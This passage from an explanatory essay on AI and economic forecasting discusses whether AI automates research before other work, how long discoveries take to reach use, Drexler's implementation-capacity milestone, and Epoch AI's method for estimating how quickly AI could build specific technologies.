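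If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, AI would transform offices, shops and factories before it could do all of science. Much of the impact would therefore come before the full R&D milestone, whereas critics expect it to come afterward. Discoveries made after the milestone would also spread sooner, because AI would already be doing much of the work of production and adoption.

### Why AI research might come first

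Other forecasters expect AI companies to automate their own research long before most other work. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, explains that AI research is digital, easy to score, as Chan and colleagues noted, and the work AI companies know best. Better AI would then find further improvements to AI.

The article uses an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that this loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one. In recent years, better algorithms have roughly tripled, each year, the number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run. Three years of progress in one would therefore turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million, each of them more capable. They would then work on chips, robots and the rest of the economy. The best-known scenario of this kind is AI Futures Project's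 *AI 2027* (2025), which predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that the loop would go far, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. They point to an estimate for American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and below 1 a shortage of either holds back output. If the same figure applied to AI research, and computing power made up half of its cost, even unlimited AI researchers could speed it up only about fivefold:

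0.5^(0.7 / (0.7 − 1)) ≈ 5

But nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit. They call a runaway loop unlikely but do not rule it out.

80,000 Hours accepts that digital scientists would soon need robots to make much further progress in the physical world, and expects robotics to become the world's most profitable activity at that point. Even forecasters who think AI research comes first therefore expect a period in which AI is excellent at thinking but has too few robots for physical work.

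Evidence from 2026 suggests that, in at least one field, AI is further along in automating digital research than ordinary work. AI appears to have solved mathematical problems that experts had worked on for decades, while AI companies still earn a tiny fraction of what knowledge workers earn. This counts against a simple prediction that ordinary jobs are always automated first. But it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, because mathematics relies on the abstract reasoning that they expected AI to master early, and their argument is about automating all of R&D.

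If AI research does come first, the length of the lag depends on how long people go on doing the later work. In the 40-year example, suppose that invention becomes ten times faster at once, while the other stages keep their old pace until AI can do nearly all work. A discovery that starts its journey on the first day would then take:

| Gap between automating research and automating nearly all work | Total lag |
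|---|---|
| None | 12.5 years |
| 3 years | 14.5 years |
| 10 years | 20 years |
| 20 years | 24 years |
| The rest is never automated | 35.5 years |

A three-year gap adds only two years to the total, because development of the discovery continues in the meantime. To defend the strong reading against the research-first view, a critic would therefore have to show that robots and general-purpose AI workers arrive many years after automated research, not just some time after it.

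### Discoveries nobody has used yet

The historical lags start from a discovery, but AI that automated engineering would not have to wait for new discoveries. It could start with all the existing discoveries that nobody has yet turned into useful products.

Space technology once belonged to this stock. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before satellites could feasibly operate in the fixed positions he proposed. Both ideas needed engineers to build the pumps, guidance systems and launchers, and someone to pay for them, but neither needed new laws of physics.

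There are present-day examples too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran an experimental nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt from 1965 to 1969, but the design has never become a standard commercial power plant. AI tools have predicted far more stable materials than laboratories have made and tested.

In the 40-year example, a technology that has already been invented needs another 35 years at the old pace, but only 12 with full-chain automation. If it has also completed development and regulation, the remaining time falls from 21 years to 6. The first large effects of automated engineering would therefore probably come from old discoveries, and some could arrive before AI had made any important new ones.

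The value of this stock is hard to estimate because many ideas are unused for good reasons. Some would have taken more engineering than the expected profit could justify, and cheap AI labour could make these worth developing. Others are illegal or solve a problem that customers don't have. The molten-salt reactor faces several obstacles, including corrosive salts, licensing and competition from designs that utilities already know. Potter's estimates also suggest that inventors rarely overlooked a good idea for long, but the estimates don't cover inventions that nobody developed further.

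AI could also bring well-known methods to places that don't yet use them. In Erdil and Barnett's growth figures, almost 30% of American productivity growth comes from sources other than R&D and extra capital, such as better management and the spread of knowledge. Much of this needed no scientific breakthrough. Poor countries, which often adopt technologies decades after rich ones, would have even more to gain, but they would still need money to buy equipment.

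### Whether a wider milestone is circular

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building things atom by atom, states the full-chain view broadly in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*. He says the key concept is "general implementation capacity", meaning people's ability to achieve broad goals because AI helps them "design, develop, deploy, apply, and adapt" complex systems at scale. The last three verbs cover much of what earlier sections called complementary investment and diffusion.

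The objection works best against a milestone that covers only research. Drexler's concept avoids this weakness by including implementation, but a critic may suspect that it does so by definition. If AI is defined as able to put any technology into use, it is hardly surprising that technologies get used. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a LessWrong post, dismisses as a truism the claim that more implementation capacity creates a "hypercapable world."

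Whether this criticism is fair depends on how a forecaster defines the milestone. "AI can do the work of building plants and reorganising firms" describes an ability. AI could have that ability while patients were still completing clinical trials, voters were blocking power lines and owners were keeping their old machines. The claim that the world would change soon after AI gained this ability is therefore a prediction that could be wrong.

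The milestone "AI has taken over most of the work of production and adoption" is itself an economic change. Reaching it is a large part of the impact, so there can be almost no lag afterward. A forecaster who chose this milestone would have answered the objection by definition.

Suppose AI automates digital research in 2030 and changes most people's lives in 2050, a lag of 20 years. If a forecaster instead measures the lag from the year when AI does most of the economy's work, say 2048, it shrinks to two years, but people still have to wait until 2050. To predict the 2048 milestone, the forecaster still has to account for delays from permits, old equipment and reluctant customers over the other 18 years.

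People can measure progress towards narrow milestones. OpenAI can count how many problems its model solves, but nobody has a comparable test of whether AI could reorganise a hospital. The objection is therefore strongest against the milestones that are easiest to forecast. A useful forecast would give a date for the ability and a separate estimate of the lag, so readers could disagree with either.

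Drexler's definition leaves some room for the objection because it is about AI helping people achieve their goals. If people disagree about those goals, as they do over new housing or data centres, greater capacity alone won't settle the argument.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Few people have made such estimates for particular technologies, according to Epoch AI's essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). The essay responds to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks they would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light a year or two into this process.

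The essay divides this argument in two. One part says that automating AI research would quickly make AI far more capable than human experts, which the essay considers quite plausible. The other says that enough of these AIs could build such technologies within a couple of years. That would follow if the main obstacle were a shortage of extremely good workers, but hardly anyone has checked whether it is. The essay proposes a method in three steps:

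1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. A self-replicating space probe, for instance, would have to land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward.
2. State what AI can do, how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what robots or other equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

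The essay mentions only one public example that meets this description, Binder's work on a simple solar power system that robots could build. He finds that the system could double in size within weeks, much faster than the whole economy does in his main calculation, partly because he chose a product that needs few other industries. Other researchers have worked out how future technologies might function, but they rarely said how much AI labour would shorten the work.

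Critics may reply that nobody can model an AI much smarter than people, so the essay starts with a weaker assumption, such as a billion AIs that match the best human experts at thinking. If these AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones presumably could too. Otherwise, the calculation would at least show which obstacle a smarter AI would have to overcome. This approach works well for obstacles such as a slow test, but less well if the smarter AI finds a way to avoid the test.

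The essay uses Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as evidence that people can analyse a technology correctly long before it exists, and admits that it picked successes. The same cases show that a correct analysis reveals little about timing. Both men were right about what was possible, but building it took 41 years in Tsiolkovsky's case and 19 in Clarke's.

Whether Cotra's claim holds may depend mainly on how many physical tests have to be done one after another. Drexler considers the principles of atomically precise manufacturing straightforward, but he expects a long chain of development that starts with engineered proteins and continues through several more generations of materials and devices. Suppose there are five generations, each of which needs ten rounds of building and testing. If each round takes a week, the whole chain takes about a year, as Cotra suggests. If each round takes a month, the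 chain takes more than four years, and if each takes six months, it takes 25 years.

These numbers are invented. A million extra AI researchers would change them only by making rounds shorter or fewer. Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. That would be right if AI could simulate each device accurately enough to get it working within a few attempts. If the devices kept failing for reasons the simulations missed, the pace would depend on how quickly robots could build and test the next version.
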